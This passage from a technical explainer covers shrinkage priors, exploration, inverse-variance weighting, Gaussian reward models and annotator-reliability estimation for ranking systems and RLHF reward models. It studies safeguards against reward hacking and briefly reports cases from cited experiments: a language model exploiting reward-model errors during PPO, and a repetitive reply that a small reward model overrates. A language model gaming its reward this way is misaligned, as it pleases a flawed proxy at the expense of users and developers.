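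The shape of the prior affects how much the estimates for exceptional items shrink. In *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied experiments that compare two versions of a web product, where the most impressive results tend to be partly luck. Suppose an observed effect is 5, and the noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 1. A normal prior centered on zero halves the estimate to 2.5, while a Laplace prior with the same center, which allows for more extreme values, lowers it only to about 3.6. Results from an actual product team fit the Laplace pattern better, with large effects needing less correction. Like the normal prior, the Beta prior shrinks every item with the same number of ratings by the same proportion, so it may shrink the estimate for a truly outstanding new response too much. Deng and colleagues also report that experimenters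 sometimes doubt whether past experiments represent the new feature they are testing, and a formula for $\kappa$ cannot resolve this doubt.

### Posterior mean, lower bound or random draw

Once each response has a posterior, the developer still has to choose how to rank them. The posterior mean is the simplest choice. A lower bound subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation and so demands good evidence of quality. Thompson sampling draws one value at random from each posterior and shows the response with the highest draw. The three rules give these results with the Beta(5,5) prior:

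| Response | Posterior mean | Mean minus two standard deviations | Chance of the highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.599 | 0.568 | 16% |
| B | 0.650 | 0.442 | 53% |
| C | 0.583 | 0.310 | 30% |
| D | 0.500 | 0.381 | 1% |

The lower bound favors established items. A comes first by a wide margin, and C falls behind D, which has a mediocre but longer record. Subtracting only 0.6 standard deviations would be enough to put A ahead of B. Thompson sampling gives new items a chance, and it picks C almost twice as often as A, although C has the lower posterior mean. It almost never picks D, because 60 ratings are enough to make a very high rate unlikely.

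The difference grows over time because only the responses that users see collect ratings. Suppose B would really please 62% of users and C 75%. A chatbot that always shows the response with the highest posterior mean shows B. B's estimate settles near 0.62, above C's 0.583, so C gets no more ratings and its estimate never changes. Underestimates like this persist, whereas if the chatbot had overrated C, users would have seen it and their ratings would have corrected the mistake. With Thompson sampling, C would soon collect more ratings, and after another hundred, 75 of them thumbs-up, its estimate would be 0.73.

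### Three systems that shrink and explore

*Mitigating Exploitation Bias in Learning to Rank* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies this loop in search engines. Many search engines use past clicks both as the training target and as an input to the ranking model. A new document has no clicks, so a model that relies on them ranks it low. In one ordinary ranker, the click rate received 59% of the total input weight.

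In EBRank, a method by Yang and colleagues, a linear model predicts $a$ from features other than clicks, such as how well the text matches the query, and $b$ is fixed at 5. Clicks then update the estimate through the Beta formula. They train the prior by choosing the parameters that make the observed clicks most probable, averaged over all values of $\theta$. EBRank also adds a bonus for documents that users have rarely seen, so it explores without random draws.

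They tested it on public search datasets with simulated clicks. Each query began with five to ten documents, and new ones kept arriving. The table gives the quality of the top five results at the end, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

| Ranker | MQ2007, no click history | MQ2007, with clicks | MSLR-30K, with clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignores clicks | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.506 |
| Ordinary, click rate as input | 0.385 | 0.579 | 0.491 |
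| Same idea, but predicts missing click rates | 0.597 | 0.791 | 0.557 |
| UCBRank | 0.593 | 0.799 | 0.703 |
| EBRank | 0.596 | 0.849 | 0.762 |

The ordinary ranker did worse with click data than without it. Much of this drop comes from the experiment entering a click rate of zero for documents nobody had seen, as if users had seen and rejected them. UCBRank is the fairer comparison. Like EBRank, it keeps clicks separate and explores, but it uses the feature-based estimate only until a document has been shown. EBRank beats UCBRank by 0.05 to 0.06 when clicks are available and does about as well without them. The simulation also gave EBRank the exact probability that a user looks at each position, which a real search engine has to estimate.

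*BayesCNS* (Ardywibowo, Sunki and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test of a similar approach in a large search system at Apple. A neural network predicts a prior for each item's interaction counts from features such as its text and category. The prior is a Gamma distribution, which plays the same role for counts as the Beta does for shares. The system draws values from each item's posterior and gives them to the existing ranking model in place of the raw counts. It also gradually discounts old evidence, which moves the estimate back toward the prior and keeps the system exploring as tastes change.

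The test ran for a month and added millions of new items, equal to 22.81% of the original index. The measure of how often new items appeared rose from 7.62% with the old system to 18.22%. The success measure, which counts favorable actions by users, rose from 1.76% to 2.81%. Across five groups, the success gain ranged from 0.01 to 5.17 points and was largest in the groups where new items gained the most impressions. This suggests that the old system had not been showing people some items they wanted. The test compared the complete method with a system that made no allowance for new items, so it can't separate the effect of the prior from that of the random draws.

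Han and colleagues' system chooses among versions of an advertisement on the gaming platform Roblox. It shrinks the estimate at each level toward the estimate at the level above. The levels run from the version up through its campaign, the advertised game and the audience to the platform average. Suppose $\kappa = 200$ and a version has five plays from 50 impressions. If its campaign averages 5%, its estimate is $(10+5)/250$, or 6%. Shrinking it toward a platform average of 2% would give 3.6%. A version with no data takes its campaign's estimate. This was the case for about 17% of the candidates in their data.

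They replayed a few hundred logged requests, in which the system had to pass 600 of more than 1,000 candidates to a slower ranking model. Compared with a baseline of one random version per campaign, choosing the 600 at random raised the predicted rate at which users start the game by 2.80%, Thompson sampling raised it by 8.14%, and choosing by posterior mean raised it by 9.51%.

The posterior mean did better because the replay was frozen. The system could not learn from showing a new version, so exploration lowered the result by 1.37 points and brought no benefit. Han and colleagues argue that the sampled rule would gain more than 8.14% in live use, which is plausible, but they give no figures from their live test. The replay also scored each choice by a deployed ranking model's predictions, not by what users did, so if that model scores new versions too low, the replay does too.

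### What a feature-based prior gets wrong

A prior based on an item's group or features reduces the disadvantage of being new, and is especially useful when individual records are almost empty. In *Dynamic Hierarchical Empirical Bayes*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2018) describe an Adobe client whose individual keyword bids had clicks on only about 10% of days, and about 98% of those days brought no revenue. Most bids would get an estimate of zero from their own records alone. Yuan and colleagues add data from related bids, and use the data to determine whether to group them by keyword, location or something else.

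But an excellent version in a weak campaign now starts with a lower estimate than a poor version in a strong campaign. The prior gives items that resemble popular ones the advantage that the popular items themselves had before.

*On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) measured how large this effect can become. The study covered three recommenders that predict a new item's appeal from its text and images, after learning from a recommender trained on purchases and other interactions. One of them, GoRec, ranked 12,601 new items in an Amazon electronics dataset. Across all users' top 20 lists, 50 items took 27.6% of the places and 1,326 others never appeared. The favored items often resembled products in the top 1% by popularity, but many of them interested only a few users.

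These recommenders do not use later clicks to correct their predictions. An empirical Bayes system would lower an estimate that started too high as users ignored the item. An item whose estimate started too low would still depend on exploration to be shown to users.

Meehan and Pauwels also tested a simple remedy. Their models represent each item as a vector, and items with longer vectors rank higher for nearly everyone, so the researchers moved each vector's length closer to the average. This is a second round of shrinkage, applied to the predicted popularity. With GoRec on the electronics data, a measure of how evenly the top 20 places were spread across items rose from 0.15 to 0.33, while recall fell from 3.8% to 3.6%. On a dataset of short videos, evenness rose from 0.32 to 0.49 and recall did not fall.

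### Do reward models shrink or only penalize?

Reward models for chatbots have the same problem with rare comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first response has a 73% chance of winning that single comparison. Whichever response wins, the fitted margin between the two is infinite, like C's score under the click loss. The third response therefore has a 27% chance of getting the highest fitted reward.

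Adding five imaginary wins for each side would solve this. The single comparison would give a margin of 0.18, and the thousand comparisons a margin of about 0.99, close to the true value of 1. Zhu and colleagues get a similar result by moving every label toward the model's current prediction after each pass through the training data. The model learns slowly from a pair that appears only once, so the label softens before the margin has grown much. When a pair is compared often, the model reaches the right margin before the labels soften much.

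This is true shrinkage during reward training, but it is harder to apply to real preference data, where nearly every pair appears only once. The relevant count is then the number of similar pairs, and the network determines which pairs are similar.

Most work on uncertainty in reward models applies it after training. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) train a reward model in the ordinary way, then estimate how far its parameters could vary while still fitting the data and a normal prior. This gives a variance for each reply's reward, which is larger for replies unlike those in training. When choosing among replies, they subtract a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from each reward, but the reward model's own scores don't change.

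In their experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment and labeled the training data for a 70-million-parameter reward model. The small model then picked the best of up to 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the large model's score for the chosen reply began to fall once there were many candidates, because the small model increasingly picked replies it had overrated. The penalty considerably improved the results. In a separate run with reinforcement learning, the small model gave a score of 7.1 to a reply that kept repeating phrases about integrity and quality, while the large model gave it −0.9.

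A common alternative is to train several reward models and penalize replies on which they disagree, as in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024). Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining such models are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

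The average is over the models' rewards $r$. Lowering $\beta$ makes the result more pessimistic, moving it from near the mean reward when $\beta$ is large toward the lowest reward as $\beta$ approaches zero. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the result equals $\mu - s^2/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the strength of the KL penalty as $\beta$, so the developer doesn't have to choose another number. But this can make the uncertainty penalty very large. With the value of 0.05 that Ackermann and colleagues used, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers a reply's score by 2.5 points. The normal approximation can also fail. Suppose eight of ten models give a reply 2 points and the other two give it −2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives −1.8, while the approximation gives −13, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues point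 out this problem but still recommend the approximation as the default because small ensembles can't show the true shape of the distribution.

The derivation also shows that a Bayesian treatment doesn't have to be pessimistic. Averaging over the uncertain reward inside the formula for the optimal language model gives $\mu + s^2/2\beta$, where the second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The pessimistic penalty comes from an added assumption that an adversary picks the reward.

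A penalty for uncertainty treats rare cases differently from shrinkage. For a fifth response with no thumbs-up from two ratings, shrinkage under Beta(5,5) raises the estimate from 0 to 0.417, and subtracting two standard deviations then lowers it to 0.143. Because the penalty can only lower an uncertain reply's score, an optimized chatbot will tend toward familiar kinds of replies, even when an unusual one would be better. That is often an acceptable tradeoff for avoiding replies like the repetitive one above.

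Some methods build caution into training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give deliberately low scores, which moves the penalty into the reward model. It reports that language models trained on this reward model did better without a KL penalty than with one. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) is closer to shrinkage because it adds a term to the DPO loss that keeps the language model near its starting point. This prevents the infinite rewards that DPO can otherwise reach on pairs with a single vote.

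If a company collects new comparisons from its deployed chatbot, a penalty can also create the loop that kept C at 0.583. The chatbot avoids unfamiliar replies, so annotators never judge them and the reward model's estimates for them stay uncertain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses the same kind of variance estimate as Yang, Robeyns and colleagues for the opposite purpose, to choose which comparisons to show people next.

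## When does weighting by inverse variance help, and when does it neglect hard cases?

Inverse-variance weighting is the best way to average unbiased measurements of one quantity. In reward training, however, the observations often measure different quantities, and developers have to estimate the variances. The weights can then favor popular responses or cases that the model already predicts well.

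### Why one over the variance?

Suppose a developer has several independent measurements of the same quantity, each correct on average, and measurement $i$ has variance $v_i$. A weighted average whose weights sum to one has variance $\sum w_i^2 v_i$. Moving a little weight from measurement $j$ to measurement $i$ changes this at the rate $2w_iv_i - 2w_jv_j$. At the minimum no such move can help, so $w_iv_i$ must be the same for every measurement. This gives

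$$w_i = \frac{1/v_i}{\sum_j 1/v_j}, \qquad \text{variance of the average} = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/v_j}$$

*Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on forecasting time series, derives the same weights and notes that they give the most precise unbiased weighted average.

With two measurements of variance 1 and 4, a plain average has variance 1.25, which is worse than using the precise measurement alone. Inverse-variance weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lower the variance to 0.8, so the noisy measurement is worth keeping, but only with a small weight.

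The result depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the measurements are unbiased. If the more precise measurement is 2 points too high, the expected squared error is 3.36 with the inverse-variance weights and 2.25 with equal weights. Clicks on misleading titles violate this assumption, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

Weighting by inverse variance also assumes that the developer knows the variances. Suppose two batches of ten people rate the same response, and nine approve in one batch and six in the other. The batches are equally informative, so the best estimate is 75%. But if the developer computes each batch's variance from its own approval rate, the weights are 111 and 42 and the estimate is 82%, because the batch that happened to be more lopsided appears more precise.

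The third assumption is that the model is correct. For an average, this means that all the measurements are of the same quantity, which is not true of the chatbot's four responses.

### What happens to the four responses?

An approval rate of $p$ from $n$ ratings has an estimated variance of $p(1-p)/n$, so its weight is $n/(p(1-p))$.

| Response | Record | Weight | Share of defined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
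| A | 600 of 1,000 | 4,167 | 93% |
| B | 8 of 10 | 62.5 | 1% |
| C | 2 of 2 | undefined | – |
| D | 30 of 60 | 240 | 5% |

C has an estimated variance of zero because its two raters agreed, so the formula, taken literally, gives infinite weight to the response with the least data. Shrinking C's estimate from 100% to 58.3% with the Beta(5,5) prior reduces its weight to about 8.

A dominates mainly because it has so many ratings. The weighted average of A, B and D is 59.7%, almost exactly A's rate. That would be a good estimate if all the responses pleased the same share of users, but the developer wants to know how they differ. With these weights, a reward model with shared parameters would mostly fit A.

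A developer can reduce this tilt toward popular responses by accounting for real differences in approval between responses. If true approval rates vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance of a response's observed rate around the group average is $\tau^2 + p(1-p)/n$. With $\tau = 0.067$, from the empirical Bayes calculation, A's share of the weight falls from 93% to 56%, while D gets 31% and B gets 13%. However many ratings a response collects, its weight can't exceed $1/\tau^2$, or about 223, because more ratings on A provide no more information about the other responses.

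### Win rates and log-odds give opposite weights

The weights also depend on the scale of the quantity being estimated. Suppose 100 people compare two replies. The developer may want the probability that the first one wins, or the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is the margin in the Bradley-Terry model. The slope of the log-odds with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, so the variance becomes approximately

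$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{p^2(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

and the weight is $n\,p(1-p)$, with $p(1-p)$ now multiplying instead of dividing.

| Win rate in 100 votes | Standard error of win rate | Weight | Standard error of log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 400 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 90% | 3 points | 1,111 | 0.33 | 9 |

A lopsided vote gives a more precise estimate of the win rate than an even split does, but a less precise estimate of the margin in log-odds. Going from 50–50 to 55–45 raises the log-odds by 0.20, while going from 90–10 to 95–5 raises them by 0.75.

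Weighting win rates instead of log-odds can noticeably change a learned reward. In the length example, one fitted win rate had to cover both easy pairs (90%) and hard pairs (40%), and equal weights gave 65%. With 100 votes on each group, inverse-variance weighting gives 76% when applied to the win rates and 58% when applied to the log-odds. The results differ because the model wrongly assumes that both groups have the same true win rate. If they did, the two scales would give nearly the same answer.

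Reward models usually train on the Bradley-Terry loss, which already includes the inverse-variance weights for log-odds. Its curvature at the fitted margin is $p(1-p)$ per vote, so 100 votes contribute a total curvature of 25 for an even split and 9 for a 90% win rate. If a developer also multiplies the loss by $1/(p(1-p))$ because lopsided votes have less variance, this cancels the built-in weights and makes the estimate of the margin less precise.

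### When a network predicts the variance

Most preference data have only one observation per case, so a developer can't compute a separate variance for each. A common alternative is to have a neural network predict it. For a numerical target $y$, such as a star rating, the network outputs both a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a normal distribution:

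$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term is a squared error with inverse-variance weights, and the first keeps the network from predicting an enormous variance everywhere. But the network can still lower the loss by raising the variance, without improving its prediction. If its error is 2, raising the variance from 1 to 4 cuts the loss from 2 to 1.19.

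*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) explains how weighting by inverse variance can stall learning. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. If the predicted variance matches the squared error, the slope is $1/(\mu-y)$, so larger errors produce smaller corrections. Regions that the network happens to fit early get a low variance and more weight, so the network fits them still better, while regions it fits badly get a high variance and lose weight.

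Giving less weight to a badly fitted region is right if the region is full of random ratings, but wrong if it is merely harder to learn. A large error, like a high training loss, doesn't show which is true.

Their simplest experiment used a sine curve, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. The same kind of network trained on the negative log-likelihood still had part of the curve wrong after 10 million. It first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance to match, and then began to fit the curve from the left. The predicted variance is about 0.0001 in a well-fitted region and about 0.09 where errors are around 0.3, so a point in the well-fitted region gets about 900 times the weight. In the experiment, the effective chance of sampling a point from the poorly fitted region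 fell to about a hundredth of what it would be under equal weights.

Seitzer and colleagues found the same pattern beyond the artificial sine-curve test, in a task called ObjectSlide, where a network predicts how an object will move after an agent acts. The network trained with the NLL predicted easy cases very accurately, but it assigned a high variance to a long tail of hard cases instead of learning to predict them. Those hard cases mattered most because they involved nontrivial physical interactions.

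### The β-NLL remedy

To weaken this effect, Seitzer and colleagues multiply each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$. Training treats this factor as a constant. The slope for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary NLL. With $\beta = 1$ the mean trains as it would on squared error, though the network still learns a variance. With $\beta = 0.5$ the weight is one over the standard deviation, which reduces the 900-fold difference on the sine curve to 30-fold. The next table shows the size of the slope when the predicted standard deviation equals the error.

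| Error | NLL ($\beta=0$) | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

On ObjectSlide, the typical prediction error was 0.0192 with the NLL, 0.0064 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.0068 with squared error. On a harder task with a robot arm, the errors were 0.00163, 0.00096 and 0.00103. In both cases, $\beta = 0.5$ was much more accurate than the NLL but only slightly more accurate than squared error, which does not weight examples. On 12 standard regression datasets, squared error was statistically tied with the most accurate method every time, while $\beta = 0.5$ was tied on seven and the NLL on five. On these datasets, learned variances would not have helped a developer who needs only the predicted score.

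The evidence for them is better in audio. In *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Uncertainty in Learning Complex Spectral Mapping for Single-Channel Speech Enhancement*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2022) trained networks to remove background noise from speech. On the noisiest recordings, networks trained with the NLL scored 1.11 on a standard measure of perceived quality, no better than the unprocessed recordings, while those trained with squared error scored 1.63. Raising the minimum standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.01 brought the NLL score up to 1.59, and adding the $\beta = 0.5$ weights brought it to 1.74. Squared error still reproduced the clean signal slightly more accurately, at 10.24 decibels against 9.83, so the better choice depends on whether perceived quality or accuracy matters more to the user.

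The $\beta$-NLL remains in use. *Halo* (2026), a paper on improving forecasts with learned variances, uses it with $\beta = 0.5$.

### Does the problem persist in large networks?

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, generally did not see this failure in networks that had enough parameters to fit all their training data and were trained until the mean predictions stopped improving. For ten properties of small molecules, they compared a model trained with the NLL to one that gives every example the same variance, which amounts to squared error. The NLL was 4% to 7% less accurate on four properties and about as accurate or better on the other six. The $\beta$-NLL matched or beat the NLL on all ten, usually by a little. Inverse-variance weighting therefore seems to reduce accuracy only modestly in this setting, far less than in the collapse on the sine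 curve.

Jordahn and colleagues found a different problem. Once a network has memorized its training data, its training errors are near zero, so the variances that minimize the loss shrink toward zero too. Weighting by these variances would be harmful, because a wrong label that the network had memorized would look as reliable as a correct one. The researchers instead fit the variances afterward, on data the network has not trained on, and leave the mean predictions unchanged. This gives trustworthy estimates of uncertainty, but too late to weight the training that produced the means.

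It is unclear which finding applies to reward models. Developers usually train them for a single epoch, well short of memorization, which leaves the models little time to learn cases they neglected at first. But reward models start from language models that already represent text in great detail, whereas Seitzer and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a network whose early features are too coarse to fit the curve.

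### Rare cases and the opposite weighting

Rare cases are especially exposed, since networks tend to predict them badly. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, study problems such as guessing a person's age from a photograph when the dataset has few very old people. They argue that the NLL gives the weakest corrections to the rare examples that need the strongest ones. Their method, DUO, reverses the weighting. The squared error of each example gets the weight

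$$1 + w(y)\,\sigma(x)$$

where $w(y)$ is larger the rarer the age, and $\sigma(x)$ is the predicted standard deviation, which training again treats as a constant. A separate loss trains the variance without affecting the mean.

On the AgeDB dataset, the average error for ages with fewer than 20 training photographs fell from 13.4 years with squared error to 9.9 with DUO. For ages with more than 100 photographs, it rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0. Part of the gain came from another component, which arranges the network's internal representations by age. Without it, the error on rare ages was 10.8. Balanced MSE, which corrects for how common each age is but learns no variances, had an error of 9.7 on rare ages, though DUO did better on two other error measures for those ages.

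Examples of rare ages in this dataset are usually labeled correctly. With preference data, a high predicted variance may come from careless votes rather than rarity, and DUO's weights would then concentrate training on those votes. Weighting by variance assumes that cases are hard to predict because they are rare, while weighting by inverse variance assumes that their labels are unreliable.

### Gaussian reward models

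Pairwise votes have no numerical target, so a reward model can't use the NLL above directly. It can still learn variances by treating the reward of each reply as a distribution, an idea that goes back to a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. A Gaussian reward model predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for every reply. The standard deviation stands for how much the reply's value varies from one judgment to the next. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

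$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a difference in means of 1 and both standard deviations at 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, A wins 64%. A Bradley-Terry model can represent that drop only by shrinking the margin from 1.15 to 0.57.

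The model also has a built-in form of inverse-variance weighting. The denominator divides the slope of the loss, so when two replies have equal means, doubling their standard deviations halves the correction from each vote. In principle, this could cause the same neglect of hard cases.

A reward model that predicts a distribution for each reward can be hard to train. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) built one for robot tasks in *PEARL*. Their loss includes rewards drawn at random from each distribution, and because the randomness mostly adds error, training pushes all the variances toward zero. They prevent this by penalizing distributions that become too narrow, so the overall level of uncertainty depends partly on a setting the developer chose.

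The model still helped when labels were noisy. Liu and colleagues transferred preference labels from one robot task to another, and the transferred labels were right about 75% of the time. Robots trained with the Gaussian rewards succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, compared with 71% for ordinary rewards. The Gaussian model was also more robust when Liu and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% to 30% of the labels.

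### Why pairwise votes can't fix both the mean and the variance

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise votes do not determine a unique Gaussian reward model. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted vote probabilities unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and so does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Votes therefore can't distinguish means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 from means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

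This ambiguity has limited effect because rescaling everything doesn't change the ranking of the replies or which one is most uncertain. It does change how strongly a given KL penalty holds back a language model trained on the reward.

A shortage of comparisons is probably the bigger obstacle. A prompt with two replies yields one win rate, from which the model must infer a difference in means and two standard deviations. An even split implies equal means but is compatible with any standard deviations. Only comparisons with other replies, or a network that generalizes from similar prompts, can supply the missing information. In their experiments, Gaussian models trained on votes alone were about as accurate as Bradley-Terry models, and the Gaussian models' predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

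### How two anchors solve it

Fang and colleagues add information about individual replies. They choose two quality thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and label each reply by whether its value exceeds each one, which sorts replies into roughly bad, normal and good. Under the Gaussian model, the probability that a reply exceeds threshold $k$ is

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right)$$

Let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, so that $r - \tau_k = s z_k$. Subtracting the equation for the second threshold from that for the first eliminates $r$, which gives

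$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a reply above the lower threshold and 16% put it above the upper one, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. One threshold would not be enough to determine both values, since 84% above −1 fits both a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.

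Training minimizes the loss on the votes, with soft labels for split votes, plus 0.1 times a loss on the anchor labels. Fang and colleagues prove that the errors in the mean and standard deviation shrink as data accumulate, at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets. In simulations where the true values were known, models recovered the mean and standard deviation only when trained with anchor labels.

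### Results with anchors

The four preference datasets each contain about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. In one of them, PersonalLLM, the ten "voters" are reward models. The anchor labels came from a reward model called Skywork and two DeepSeek language models that graded each reply. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for reward models with one billion parameters.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
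|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The anchors helped most on MultiPref, where the Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels did worse than guessing. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes scored 58.6% on the same dataset, matching or beating two of the three anchored models. On the other datasets, the best anchored model beat the soft-label model by 0.4 to 2.7 points. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the gains across all four datasets were 0.1 to 1.3 points.

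Larger models showed a similar pattern. Skywork anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of three-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref from 71.7% to 82.1%. Among eight-billion-parameter models trained on HelpSteer2, those with anchors scored between 87.6% and 88.8%, and the Gaussian model without anchors scored 88.2%.

Fang and colleagues then used the three-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model through best-of-N selection, in which the language model wrote up to 64 replies to each of 500 prompts and the reward model picked one. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, scored the chosen replies in place of human judges. Replies picked by anchored models scored higher, and Skywork anchors gave the best results. Picking by a low quantile of the reward distribution raised scores further. The 10% quantile, for example, is $r - 1.28s$, which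 penalizes uncertain replies with the same kind of penalty that Yang, Robeyns and colleagues used.

They also trained the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. UltraRM's scores soon declined with the unanchored Gaussian model and with the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes, as the language model learned to exploit errors in the reward. The scores remained high with anchored models.

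### What do the anchors add?

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better variances, because the anchors also add information from stronger models. Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above every model that learned from its labels, and the two DeepSeek judges score 86.1% and 81.7%. Labels from these models would probably help an ordinary reward model too, but the experiments do not include a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same anchor labels, which would separate the effect of the extra labels from that of modeling variance.

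After training on HelpSteer3, the three-billion-parameter model anchored with labels from DeepSeek Flash scored 83.8%, two points above DeepSeek Flash itself, so the votes and the anchors evidently contributed different information. The method also tolerates missing labels, since models with anchors for only half the replies still outperformed nearly all the baselines.

A deeper problem is that the real anchor labels don't match the ones in the proof. The proof assumes each label is a fresh judgment of the reply, drawn from the same distribution as people's preferences, so a divisive reply sometimes passes a threshold and sometimes fails. The simulations generated labels this way, but in the experiments with real data, each source gave a reply one score, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. Skywork gives a reply the same score every time, and the researchers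 set the DeepSeek judges to vary as little as possible. So a reply that half of users love and half hate gets one label, just like a reply that everyone finds mediocre.

The standard deviations the model learns from these anchors may therefore reflect how hard the judge's label is to predict, more than how much people disagree. They can still help avoid replies that the reward model scores unreliably, which may be why the low quantiles worked well. To measure disagreement among people, a developer would need several people to grade the same reply against both thresholds.

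## Should comparisons on which annotators agree count for more?

Some preference datasets contain several people's votes on the same pair of responses, so a developer can see where annotators disagree. Agreement weighting gives pairs with lopsided votes more influence in training. This helps if the dissenting votes are mistakes, but if the dissenters have different preferences, the weights lead the reward model to overstate how many people share the majority's preference.

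### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A 3–2 vote is better evidence when three careful annotators outvote two careless ones than when the reverse happens. Usually nobody knows who is careful, because there is no list of right answers to check the votes against. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the right answers and the annotators' error rates together:

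1. Guess the right answer to each comparison, for example from the share of votes.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rate by comparing their votes with these guesses.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more influence to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In the simplest version, annotator $j$ picks the better response with probability $a_j$. If both responses are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $a_j/(1-a_j)$, and each vote for B divides them by the same factor. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time votes for A, and two who are each right 60% of the time vote for B. The odds are $9/(1.5 \times 1.5) = 4$, so A has an 80% chance of being better even though most of the annotators chose B.

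Now suppose that X, Y and Z judge ten pairs, and their accuracy is unknown. They all agree on five pairs, X and Y outvote Z on four, and X and Z outvote Y on one. Starting from vote shares, the estimates develop like this:

| Round | Chance that X and Y are right against Z | Chance that X and Z are right against Y | Accuracy of X | Accuracy of Y | Accuracy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 83% | 80% | 70% |
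| 2 | 90% | 74% | 92% | 87% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 73% | 96% | 92% | 58% |

Further rounds push X's accuracy toward 100%, at which point X's vote decides every pair. Ten pairs are far too little evidence for that.

The full version gives each annotator a table of error rates, in which $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$. If $\pi_t$ is the share of pairs whose true answer is $t$, and $y_j$ is annotator $j$'s vote, the probability that the true answer is $t$ becomes

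$$\gamma_t = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_j}}$$

This allows for ties and for habits such as calling a tie to avoid choosing. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before, though the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

### From reliability to a weight

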